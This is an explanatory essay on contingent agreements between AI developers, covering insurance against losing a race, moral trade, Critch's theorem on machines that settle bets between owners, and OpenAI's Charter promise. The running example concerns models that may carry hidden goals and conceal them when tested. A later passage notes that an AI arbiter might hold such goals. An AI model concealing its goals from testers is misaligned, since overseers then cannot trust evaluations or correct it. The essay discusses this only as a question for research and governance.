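# Contingent agreements between AI developers whose priorities depend on unsettled facts

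## What a contingent agreement between AI developers is

A contingent agreement is a deal whose duties or shares depend on how an unsettled fact turns out. With home insurance, for example, the insurer pays only if something like a fire damages the house. AI developers would mainly be dividing control, meaning the power to decide what an AI project or its systems do, for example through votes, access to models or computing power. Two rival companies could agree today that one will control a future system if such systems prove hard to keep safe, and that the other will control it if they prove easy to keep safe.

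Such a deal is worth considering because developers' priorities often differ only as a result of what they expect the facts to be. A company that thinks advanced AI will be hard to control wants time, while one that thinks existing safety methods will suffice wants to get useful products to people. Each can still care about the other's goal. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out different plans depending on how difficult safety turns out to be. If existing techniques largely suffice, Anthropic expected its work to speed up beneficial uses of AI. If the problem is hard but soluble, it would look for safe training methods and spread them. If the problem is close to insoluble, it might put its effort into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". A single company can therefore want nearly opposite things depending on the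 facts, and a rival could accept all of these plans while disagreeing about which scenario applies.

Some of these facts will become clearer with time, but developers who wait until then to negotiate may find that a bargain is no longer possible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insuring a house against lightning. The owner and insurer can both improve their prospects before the strike, but they have nothing to trade after it. Similarly, once everyone knows which company the facts favor, that company has little reason to make concessions. However, people who sign early have less knowledge and less time to reflect, which Forethought treats as a real drawback to weigh against the gains.

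### States of the world and the running example

Economists describe such deals in terms of states of the world, where a state is one complete way the unsettled facts could turn out. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu showed how to fit uncertainty into the theory of markets by treating the same object in two different states as two different goods. For example, an umbrella tomorrow if it rains and an umbrella tomorrow if it stays dry are different goods, and each can have its own price today. Arrow added that people do not need a separate market for every object in every state, because claims that pay one unit of money in a single state and nothing in the others can replace many of those markets. In the case of AI, control of a project if safety is hard and control of the same project if safety is easy are two goods, and two developers may value them very differently.

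Suppose two developers, A and B, must divide control of a joint project, with total control counted as 1. Let F be the unsettled claim that current training methods leave highly capable models with hidden goals, meaning aims that a model pursues but does not reveal when people test it. A cares most about having control if F is true, so that it can slow down and repair the models, while B cares most about having control if F is false, so that it can deploy them widely. An agreement has to fix A's share in each of the two states of the world, F true and F false, and B gets the rest.

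| State of the world | Main use of control | Even split, whatever happens | Contingent deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| F is true | A would slow down and repair | A has ½, B has ½ | A has 1, B has 0 |
| F is false | B would deploy widely | A has ½, B has ½ | A has 0, B has 1 |

The trigger is the written condition that decides which terms apply, here a finding that F is true or that it is false. A party's fallback is what it can expect if there is no deal. For A and B, the fallback is that each keeps building alone and whoever gets ahead makes the decisions.

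It is clear enough what a half share in the table means for computing power, but less clear what it means for the decision to release a model, which either happens or doesn't. If each developer has half the votes, they may block one another. A half share could also mean an even chance of making the whole decision. The contingent deal avoids some of this difficulty because one developer is in charge in each state.

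A and B may disagree because they assign different probabilities to F, or because they agree on the probability but differ in how much they value control in each state. The second difference alone is enough for a deal. In an example from Forethought, Clara cares more than David about having resources in worlds where those resources can relieve more wild animal suffering. They agree that David pays her if the world turns out that way, and she pays him if it doesn't.

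### Promises that resemble it

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the best-known proposal for sharing the gains from AI, works differently. It proposes that AI firms commit, before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous earnings, to donate part of any extremely large profits for the good of humanity. The rate would rise with a firm's profits as a share of world output. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. In the paper's illustration, a firm earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion.

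That promise is nearly unconditional. It depends only on the size of the signatory's own profits, and the amount owed is the same whether F is true or false. The money also goes to humanity at large, and the firm keeps control of every decision about its models. If B signed the clause, won the race and deployed a system that A believed had hidden goals, B would owe the world a great deal of money but would not have to give A any say over the system.

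Like a contingent agreement, though, the clause has the advantage of being cheap to sign early. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion level by 2060, with the full donation due every year afterward, and put the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million. A firm that had already reached the $5 trillion level would find the same clause much more expensive to sign, because it would be certain to owe the donation.

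The safety policies that developers write for themselves are closer in form, since they commit a company to applying certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that its model Astra was the first to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its Preparedness Framework, and that this required stronger safeguards. But OpenAI had itself written the threshold, judged whether Astra met it and decided what should follow. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that the company was supposed to update the framework with suitable safeguards before any model got that far, and had not done so when it made the designation. The campaign also credits OpenAI with pausing some training and evaluation as Astra approached the threshold, so the policy had some effect. It was still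 one-sided, because no rival gave up anything in return or could demand that OpenAI keep to it. Two developers could turn such policies into a bargain if each agreed to slow down on condition that the other did. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 proposal for shared safety standards, is a step in that direction.

A developer might also make a deal with an AI system, for instance by promising a model some future benefit if it discloses its hidden goals now. The model would then be a party to the agreement, whereas in the running example the models are only what the parties disagree about. Forethought sees a role for AI as an arbiter, where the parties choose a model and the wording of the question in advance and let the model decide the answer. That could work well for many disputes, but it is an awkward choice for F, because if current training methods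 do produce hidden goals, the arbiter may have some.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, contains a public promise that is close to a contingent agreement but not quite one. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race toward AGI that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

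This trigger would be very hard to apply because it depends on a probability. Two careful forecasters could put a rival's chances at 40 and 60 percent on the same evidence, and the rival's later success or failure would not show which forecaster had been right. Much of the evidence would be inside the rival's laboratory. Somebody would also have to decide whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. The Charter names no outside judge, so in practice OpenAI would decide.

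The words "before we do" could also let a company keep competing without breaking its word. Not For Private Gain reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. A company that expects this can accept that a rival has better-than-even odds of success within two years and still deny that the rival will get there first.

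The promise bound only OpenAI, and a rival who received its help would have owed nothing in return. The trigger also depended mainly on who was ahead, whereas A and B's depends on a fact about the technology. If a second developer had promised to assist OpenAI should OpenAI be the one close to success, the two promises together would have been a contingent agreement, with control going to whichever safety-minded project was ahead.

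OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the promise, next to a cap on shareholders' returns, among the features of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, but kept the Charter because two state attorneys general asked for it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new for-profit company "will publish" the Charter, described as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) lists a slightly firmer condition, that the company use those principles to execute the mission. A duty to publish a principle is much weaker than a duty to act on it, and the California memorandum does not mention stopping or assisting. The memorandum is also an agreement between OpenAI and the state, so a rival that thought OpenAI owed it help would probably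 have to persuade the Attorney General to take up the matter.

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI issued a new statement of principles without the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote only that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may be the company's view, but OpenAI did not withdraw the older document. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact. It noted that OpenAI had given little indication of how it now regards the promise, and asked the company to explain in its first annual report whether it remains committed and what it has done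 to prepare. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what would trigger the promise.

### What a real deal would have to settle

Each developer will sign a contingent agreement only if it expects to be better off with the deal than without one, judging by its own estimate of the odds and its own view of what control is for. A developer that is confident of winning anyway may reject a deal that looks fair to an outsider.

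They also need a trigger that someone can prove. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to whoever enforces the deal. Engineers at both companies might be privately convinced that F is true while an arbitrator has only two contradictory expert reports to go on. F may not even be observable in time. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

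What actually happens may not fit either row of the table. Hidden goals might turn up with one training method and not with another, or a third developer might overtake both A and B. A contract that leaves some states of the world without clear terms is called incomplete. The developers can fill such gaps by renegotiating, which means replacing the agreed terms with new ones after signing, but by then one developer may be much stronger than the other. The closest real case, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI with terms that depended on the arrival of AGI, ran into difficulties of this kind.

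Finally, the loser may not comply. Someone has to run the project while F is unsettled. If B runs it and F turns out to be true, B must hand a working system to a rival that intends to stop using it, and by then the system may be worth more than anything else B owns. Arrow and Debreu didn't have to address this problem because in their model every trader delivers what they promised.

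## How both sides can gain when they agree on the odds

A and B can find a deal that both prefer even if they assign the same probability to F, the claim that current training methods leave capable models with hidden goals. They may want control for different purposes depending on whether F is true, or each may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on winning everything. We assume for now that both will keep any deal they sign.

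### Priorities that depend on the facts

A credence is the probability that a party assigns to a claim. Suppose developers A and B both have a credence of 50 percent in F. Full control is worth 3 to A if F is true and 1 if F is false, and these values are reversed for B. Half the control is worth half as much. Under an even split, each developer expects ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. Under the contingent deal, A gets full control if F is true and B gets full control if F is false, so each expects ½ × 3 = 1.5. This is 50 percent more than each expects under the even split, with the same models and computing power.

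Racing is no better for them than the even split. If each has an even chance of winning all the control, whether or not F is true, each again expects 1.

A and B both gain from the contingent deal at any shared credence in F between 25 and 75 percent, not just at 50 percent. If that credence is c, the even split is worth c + ½ to A and the deal is worth 3c, so A gains when c is above 25 percent. For B, the even split is worth 1½ − c and the deal is worth 3 − 3c, so B gains when c is below 75 percent. Outside that range, one of them would refuse the deal, but they can still agree to a smaller swap. At a shared credence of 10 percent, for example, A could take all the control if F is true and keep 45 percent of it if F is false. This would raise A's expected value from 0.6 to 0.705 and B's from 1.4 to 1.485.

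Each developer measures these values on its own scale, so there is no need to compare A's 3 with B's. The two must differ in how much more control matters to them in one state than in the other, and that difference must remain once they know whether F is true. If A and B had the same values and abilities, they would then agree on what to do, and it would hardly matter which of them was in charge. For a deal at agreed odds, A has to care more than B about repairing the models, or be better at it.

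### Moral trade and its limits

The general idea is older than the debate about AI developers. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that becomes possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of its examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to that cause if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a modest sacrifice and gets something they care about more. Victoria and Paul trade whatever the facts turn out to be, whereas A and B would each give up control in one state to get it in another.

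Ord pointed out that Victoria has to trust that Paul would have gone on eating meat without the deal. Similarly, A would be giving something up for nothing if B was going to slow down anyway on learning that F is true. A contract can't do much about this because nobody can observe what B would have done. Ord also worried about perverse incentives, such as someone who doesn't care about animals starting to eat meat in the hope that others will offer them something to stop. A developer might likewise adopt reckless plans so that it can demand more for dropping them. Ord thought this would do little overall harm, because people would stop making offers that they believed made things worse. That is more reassuring when there are many small trades than when two developers make a single very large one.

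Forethought gives an example of a moral trade that depends on how a question turns out. Ava and Ben both think there is a 10 percent chance that totalism is correct, the ethical view that the world is better the more total well-being it contains. Ava thinks that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is correct, while Ben values resources equally either way. Each starts with 50 units of resources in either case, which gives Ava an expected impact of 0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, and Ava agrees to give Ben 6 of her units if it is not, slightly more than the 5.6 that would be fair at those odds. Ava's expected impact rises to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 units to 50.4.

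Trading with Ben has almost doubled Ava's impact. It could never more than double it, because Ben has only 50 high-stakes units to sell. In a large market, she could sell everything she owns in the ordinary state and hold 500 units in the high-stakes state, which would multiply her impact by about 9.2. However much she cares about the high-stakes state, the multiplier can't exceed 10, which is one divided by that state's probability.

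Because A and B can trade only with each other, their contingent deal will always be worth less than twice as much as the even split. If each cared nine times as much about control in its favored state, instead of three times, the deal would be worth 80 percent more than the even split. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the same limit for two parties who want different things. It finds much larger gains when many people, rather than two, fund something they all value slightly. For example, if a million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as a shared one, they all do a thousand times better by switching to the shared one together.

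### Insurance against losing the race

A and B could also gain if F made no difference to their priorities, provided each dislikes the risk of ending up with almost nothing. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, observed that nobody is sure who will build advanced AI first, and that most people value extra wealth less the more they already have. They concluded that a scheme for sharing the gains, similar to insurance, would generally benefit everyone. They thought the same was true of power, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

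Forethought turned this into a simple model. The United States and China race for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overrule all rivals. Forethought notes that companies could make the same kind of deal. The winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser has 1. Both sides have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. In base-10 logarithms, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0.

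If A wins with probability p, its expected utility from racing is 4p. A's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values exactly as much as this gamble, is the number whose logarithm is 4p, or 10⁴ᵖ. B's certainty equivalent is 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. At even odds, both are 10² = 100 units. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

The surplus is what a deal makes available beyond the amounts the parties need to prefer it to their fallbacks. Here it is

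S(p) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% |

As long as neither side is certain to win, some deal benefits both, but the terms become more lopsided as one side's chance of winning rises. A would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92 percent. At 99 percent, it would demand at least 91 percent of everything.

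These surpluses are so large partly because losing is so bad in the model. If the winner instead got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, each side's certainty equivalent at even odds would be 3,000, and the surplus would fall from 98 to 40 percent of the total. Those payoffs may better describe two companies competing for customers, since the runner-up often stays in business.

### The case for signing early

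Forethought argues from this model that both sides should sign as soon as possible. It assumes that they share one estimate of p, see the same evidence and update on it rationally. They then can't expect p to rise or fall, because if they did, they would already have changed their estimate. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The argument also relies on the surplus curve being concave, meaning that it bends downward everywhere. Its second derivative is −16(ln 10)²(10⁴ᵖ + 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾), which is negative for every p. The surplus therefore falls more when p moves one way than it rises when p moves equally far the other way. By Jensen's inequality, the average surplus after any uncertain change in the odds can't be higher than the surplus today.

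For example, suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning, and next month's news is equally likely to move this to 70 or 90 percent. The surplus is 8,409 units today. Next month it will be either 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685.

A may still want to wait. If the two sides always divide the surplus evenly, A gets 5,789 units by signing today. By waiting, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. B gets 4,211 by signing today and values waiting at only 3,759. B can therefore offer A better terms to sign now. For example, both would prefer a deal today that gives A 6,150 and B 3,850 to waiting. Forethought makes the general point that the side that is behind can compensate the leader for not holding out.

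These figures also suggest that a short delay does much less harm than the falling surplus implies. The average surplus drops by 724 units, but signing today instead of next month leaves the two sides only about 151 units better off in total. There will still be 10,000 units to divide next month. The surplus shrinks because the fallbacks become more valuable on average, and waiting harms the two sides only by making each one's share somewhat riskier. Delay becomes very harmful if one side wins before they sign. Evidence about F could also prevent the other kind of deal, because B would refuse the full swap if the shared credence rose to 80 percent.

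In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) was reluctant to settle early for minor concessions because the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering was small but might grow a lot. In Forethought's model, any growth that both sides expect is already part of p, so waiting for it makes sense only if the other side underestimates how much your side will grow. Tomasik also noted that holding out can go wrong. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and two years later its stock market value was lower than the offer.

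### Testing the assumptions

The gain from insurance disappears if utility is linear, that is, if each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Each side's certainty equivalent then equals the amount it expects to win, and the two add up to 10,001 units, but a deal has only 10,000 to divide. As Tomasik explains, rivals who aren't averse to risk can still trade if they value different resources, such as when one mainly needs planets and the other stars. A and B's swap of control across the two states of F is a trade of this kind. But a party with increasing returns would rather gamble. If its satisfaction grows with the square of its resources, a coin toss for everything is worth twice as much to it as a guaranteed half.

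It is hard to say which assumption fits AI developers. Founders and employees probably don't want to bet everything on one race. Investors who own shares in both companies already have some insurance and may see little need for more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that great wealth could make people's preferences more linear, because their easily satisfied wants will already have been met. If that is right, the same two parties might want an insurance deal now but see no point in one later. Still, a deal needs only one party to be risk-averse. If A has linear utility and B has logarithmic utility, A would demand about 5,000 units at even odds and B would accept 100, which leaves a surplus of almost 4,900.

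Two overconfident sides can still reach a deal, at least where losing is catastrophic. Suppose each side believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning. Each would demand 3,981 units, leaving more than 2,000 over. If the two are equally confident, a deal becomes impossible only once each puts its own chance above about 92 percent. But if the loser keeps 1,000 units and the winner gets 9,000, the threshold falls to about 73 percent, and with linear utility even slight overconfidence on both sides rules out an insurance deal. People also don't always overrate their own side. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reported a Pew survey in which over a third of Americans named China as the global leader, though the negotiators' views may be very different from the public's.

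A harder problem is that A and B may not know each other's estimates. Much of the evidence about who is ahead is inside the two companies, and Tomasik notes that each side may have an incentive to deceive the other about its strength. If B is suddenly eager to sign, A may suspect that B has had bad news and hold out for better terms. Private evidence also weakens the argument for signing early, which relied on both sides seeing the same evidence.

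The model also leaves out the damage that racing might do, and including it makes a deal more attractive. Bostrom and colleagues warned that developers in a race may spend less on safety research and be less willing to accept delays for testing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves each side with 1 unit, and that a deal would remove this risk. At even odds, the surplus for two sides with linear utility would rise from zero to about 2,000 units. With logarithmic utility and a 99 percent chance that A beats B, the surplus would rise from 9 to 85 percent of the total. Even a developer that is almost sure of finishing first could therefore have a strong reason to sign if it thinks the race is dangerous. These gains depend on the deal removing the danger, and some deals would leave it in place.

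Readers of Forethought and finm (2026), in *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post about the essay, made that objection. OscarD argued that two powers could divide the future between them and still threaten each other, fight or waste resources competing. OscarD preferred that they build one AI system together. Michael Dickens thought that if the two powers could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligent AI until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

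### Signing before anyone understands enough

The worry about early signers is that they know too little, and will later see that they reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time. Forethought distinguishes this from ordinary regret. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire may wish they had kept the money, but the purchase was still sensible. Societies don't let children take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts because of much the same worry about poor reasoning. Forethought also cites Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold the vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

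AI developers have lawyers and know their own technology, so they are less vulnerable than those citizens were. But they may still misjudge what control of very advanced AI is worth, and they might never regain what they signed away. They would also be trading control over something that affects everyone else. As Ord acknowledged, a moral trade is guaranteed to make things better only in the view of the people who make it.

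Forethought proposes several safeguards. Parties might have to show that they understand a deal before entering it, and courts could void deals more readily. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, or with unconscionably one-sided terms, but poor judgment alone isn't enough. A and B could write a broader rule into their own agreement, for instance by letting a future AI model void it if the model finds that they conceived it badly. It would be hard to tell an original mistake from later regret, since whichever developer loses control will have a strong reason to claim that it made a mistake.

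Replying to Forethought and finm, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties could agree now only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to work out the terms. They would then need less foresight, but each would know less about what it was getting, which is a drawback in a deal meant to work as insurance. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* doubted that such deals always have to be made in advance. Some agents might compensate the losers afterward as if everyone had bought insurance, though the commenter conceded that not all agents would necessarily be able to do this in time.

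Forethought's simplest safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can stake, perhaps 10 percent of their eventual claim. The cap would reduce one source of gain much more than the other. If the winner of the race had to give the loser 10 percent, the two would end up with 9,000 and about 1,000 units. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, this is worth about 3,000 units to each side, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. The cap therefore preserves more than half of the gain from insurance. But if A and B could each stake only a tenth of their half share of control, A would have 55 percent if F is true and 45 percent if it is false. Each would gain 0.05 from the deal instead of 0.5, and they would have to share control whether or not F is true.

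## Betting control on a disputed fact

A and B can also both expect to gain from a contingent deal simply because they disagree about the facts. Suppose full control is worth 1 to each developer whether or not F, the claim about hidden goals, is true. A thinks F is 80 percent likely to be true, and B thinks it is 20 percent likely. Under the contingent deal, A gets full control if F is true and B gets it if F is false. Each developer thinks it has an 80 percent chance of getting full control, so each expects 0.8 from the deal, compared with 0.5 from an even split.

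This deal is purely a bet with control as the stake, unlike the swaps that work when the developers agree on the odds. The developers can bet even if their credences are on the same side of 50 percent. If A's credence in F were 90 percent and B's were 60 percent, they could agree that A gets 70 percent of the control if F is true and none if it is false, with B getting the rest. A would then expect 63 percent of the control on average, and B would expect 58 percent. As long as neither minds risk, whenever their credences differ there is some bet that both prefer to an even split.

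### Critch's theorem

Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that when two parties with different beliefs share a machine, the machine's best policies settle bets between the parties. Critch had in mind two countries deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on what the system should do, they may build separate ones and race each other.

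Before the machine starts, the parties choose its policy, a rule for how it will act after anything it might observe. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem implies that, when the parties share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. The parties might bargain over whether A's utility should count for 50 or 60 percent, but the weight they choose stays the same whatever the machine observes.

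Critch showed that fixed weights no longer work when beliefs differ. Call the parties 1 and 2. For every Pareto-optimal policy there are two starting weights, w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that at each step the machine chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

P₁ is the probability, under party 1's original beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁ is the utility that party 1 would expect from the action under its own beliefs if the machine keeps to the policy afterward. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for party 2. Conversely, any policy that follows this rule with two positive weights is Pareto optimal.

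A machine that follows the rule judges what is good for A by A's beliefs and what is good for B by B's, rather than pooling their beliefs into a compromise estimate. It also gives more weight to whichever party predicted its observations better. If A and B start with equal weights and the machine finds that F is true, A's weight becomes ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, so A's interests now count four times as much as B's. If the parties have identical beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the ratio between the weights never changes, which gives Harsanyi's result as a special case.

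The new weights apply to everything the machine does from then on. If it later decides something unrelated to F, such as which industry to serve first, A's preferences still count four times as much as B's. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year affects none of their other decisions, but it now determines who gets the money. A and B could likewise stake control on any fact they disagree about, including one that has nothing to do with AI.

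### Why the weights have to change

To prove the theorem, Critch first assumed that the parties can choose between policies at random. The pairs of expected utilities they can reach then form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. Because of this, every Pareto-optimal policy, one where neither party can gain without the other losing, maximizes some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. The sum is w₁ times party 1's expected utility plus w₂ times party 2's, where each party calculates its own expected utility before the machine starts.

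Critch then treated the weights as probabilities. Suppose a coin lands on party 1's side with probability w₁. If it does, the world works the way party 1 believes, and only party 1's utility matters. Otherwise, the world works the way party 2 believes, and only party 2's utility matters. For a single decision-maker who can't see the coin, expected utility is exactly the weighted sum, so the best policy for that decision-maker is also the best policy for the two parties. The decision-maker would treat every observation as evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, party 1's side becomes more likely whenever party 1's beliefs gave the observation a higher probability than party 2's did.

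The coin is only a device for the proof. It ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose goals deserve attention, and Critch called it "a bit unnatural" to take this link literally. If F is true, A was right about hidden goals, but that is no evidence that A's goals are better than B's. A's goals gain weight only because both parties chose a policy that favors them if F is true.

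Critch illustrated the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

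A robot with fixed weights can't do this. Whatever the cake's color, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, cuts the cake in half if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the choices tie, but one person expects no more than 20 however the robot breaks the tie. Under Critch's rule, if the cake looks red, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, after rescaling them to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it scores 20.

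If Alice were only 60 percent sure of red and Bob only 60 percent sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each, less than half a cake, so the robot would cut the cake. Because half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, the bet appeals to both only if each is more than two thirds sure of their own color.

Developers who dislike risk would also want to stake less. In Forethought's racing model with logarithmic utility, suppose A and B bet all 10,000 units on whether F is true, and the loser keeps 1. If A thinks F is 80 percent likely and B thinks it is 20 percent likely, each would value the bet as much as about 1,585 guaranteed units, far less than the 5,000 from an even split. Critch's rule with equal starting weights would give A 8,000 units if F is true and 2,000 if it is false, with B getting the rest. Each would value that as much as about 6,060 guaranteed units.

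### The frozen lake experiment

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule and ran it on a grid representing a frozen lake. Its two owners wanted it to reach different squares. Owner 1 believed that every move would work as intended, while Owner 2 believed that the agent had a 20 percent chance of slipping into a neighboring square on each move.

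In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for Owner 2's square. By the ninth frame it had made eight moves without a slip, and it turned toward Owner 1's square. Such a run had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, under Owner 2's beliefs and 100 percent under Owner 1's. In a slippery world, the agent's first move slipped. Owner 1 had considered this impossible, so Owner 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to Owner 2's square. A developer that was completely certain about F would likewise risk losing all its influence to a single contrary finding.

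Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate how the losing owner would judge its prospects. In the world without slipping, Owner 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, Owner 1 lost hope after the first move. The researchers estimated this because an owner who expects to lose may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise noted that such contracts help only if the parties still honor them after learning who won.

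The experiment shows the rule working as predicted mathematically, but it can't show whether people would accept it. In the published NIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer suspected that people would often prefer a fairer policy to a Pareto-optimal one that favored the other party. The reviewer also doubted that people could or would describe their beliefs precisely enough. Another reviewer wanted experiments in harder environments, because the agent in this one could always observe its exact position.

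### What the theorem leaves open

Critch's most demanding assumption is that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A must know that B's credence in F is 20 percent, B must know that A knows this, and each must already have taken the other's opinion into account and still disagree. Critch acknowledged that this is unrealistic if one side has seen evidence that the other hasn't. A might then want to obtain B's evidence, perhaps by accepting a lower starting weight in exchange. Critch and Russell pointed out that the model also doesn't cover owners who keep some active control over the machine after building it.

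The theorem doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy the parties should choose. A policy that serves only A is Pareto optimal, but B would refuse it because its fallback is better. Fallbacks can also rule out less extreme terms. If A thought it had an 85 percent chance of winning a race, it would reject the full swap, which it values at only 0.8. A would demand at least a quarter of the control even if F is false, and B would then value the deal at no more than 0.6.

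Even if the developers agree on starting weights, they may still have to negotiate how to divide control. For example, if A starts with a weight of 0.2 and B with 0.8, their weights become equal if F turns out to be true, and the rule then allows any division of control in that state.

Critch also listed several harder problems. A party may exaggerate its fallback to get a higher weight, or misstate its beliefs. The machine would have to learn what its owners believe and value, because people find this very hard to write down. Critch ranked one problem as the hardest. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so others could copy or simulate it, and the model does not account for this.

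### Whether both sides really gain

A and B each expect 0.8 units of control from their bet, or 1.6 in total, but there is only 1 unit to divide, whether F is true or false. If they shared a credence c in F, the bet would be worth c to A and 1 − c to B. A would prefer it to an even split only if c were above 50 percent, and B only if c were below 50 percent, so no shared credence would make both of them better off.

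The cake bet does even worse on this measure. If Alice and Bob shared a credence c that the cake will look red, the bet would be worth 30c to her and 30(1 − c) to him, while sharing would give each of them 20. She would gain from the bet only if c were above two thirds, and he only if it were below one third. Between those values, both would lose. At 50 percent, for example, each would expect 15.

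*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) bases a test on this kind of comparison. A deal passes if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is at least one belief under which they would all prefer it, even if none of them actually holds that belief.

In one example, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They agree that whoever is right gets both dollars. In another, Agnes has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30 percent, but he is willing to invest the $1 million for half of any profit.

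| Deal | What each side expects from it | What each expects without it | Shared credences at which both gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have different priorities and agree that F is 50% likely | 1.5 each | 1 each (even split) | F between 25% and 75% |
| A and B have the same priorities and credences of 80% and 20% | 0.8 each | 0.5 each (even split) | None |
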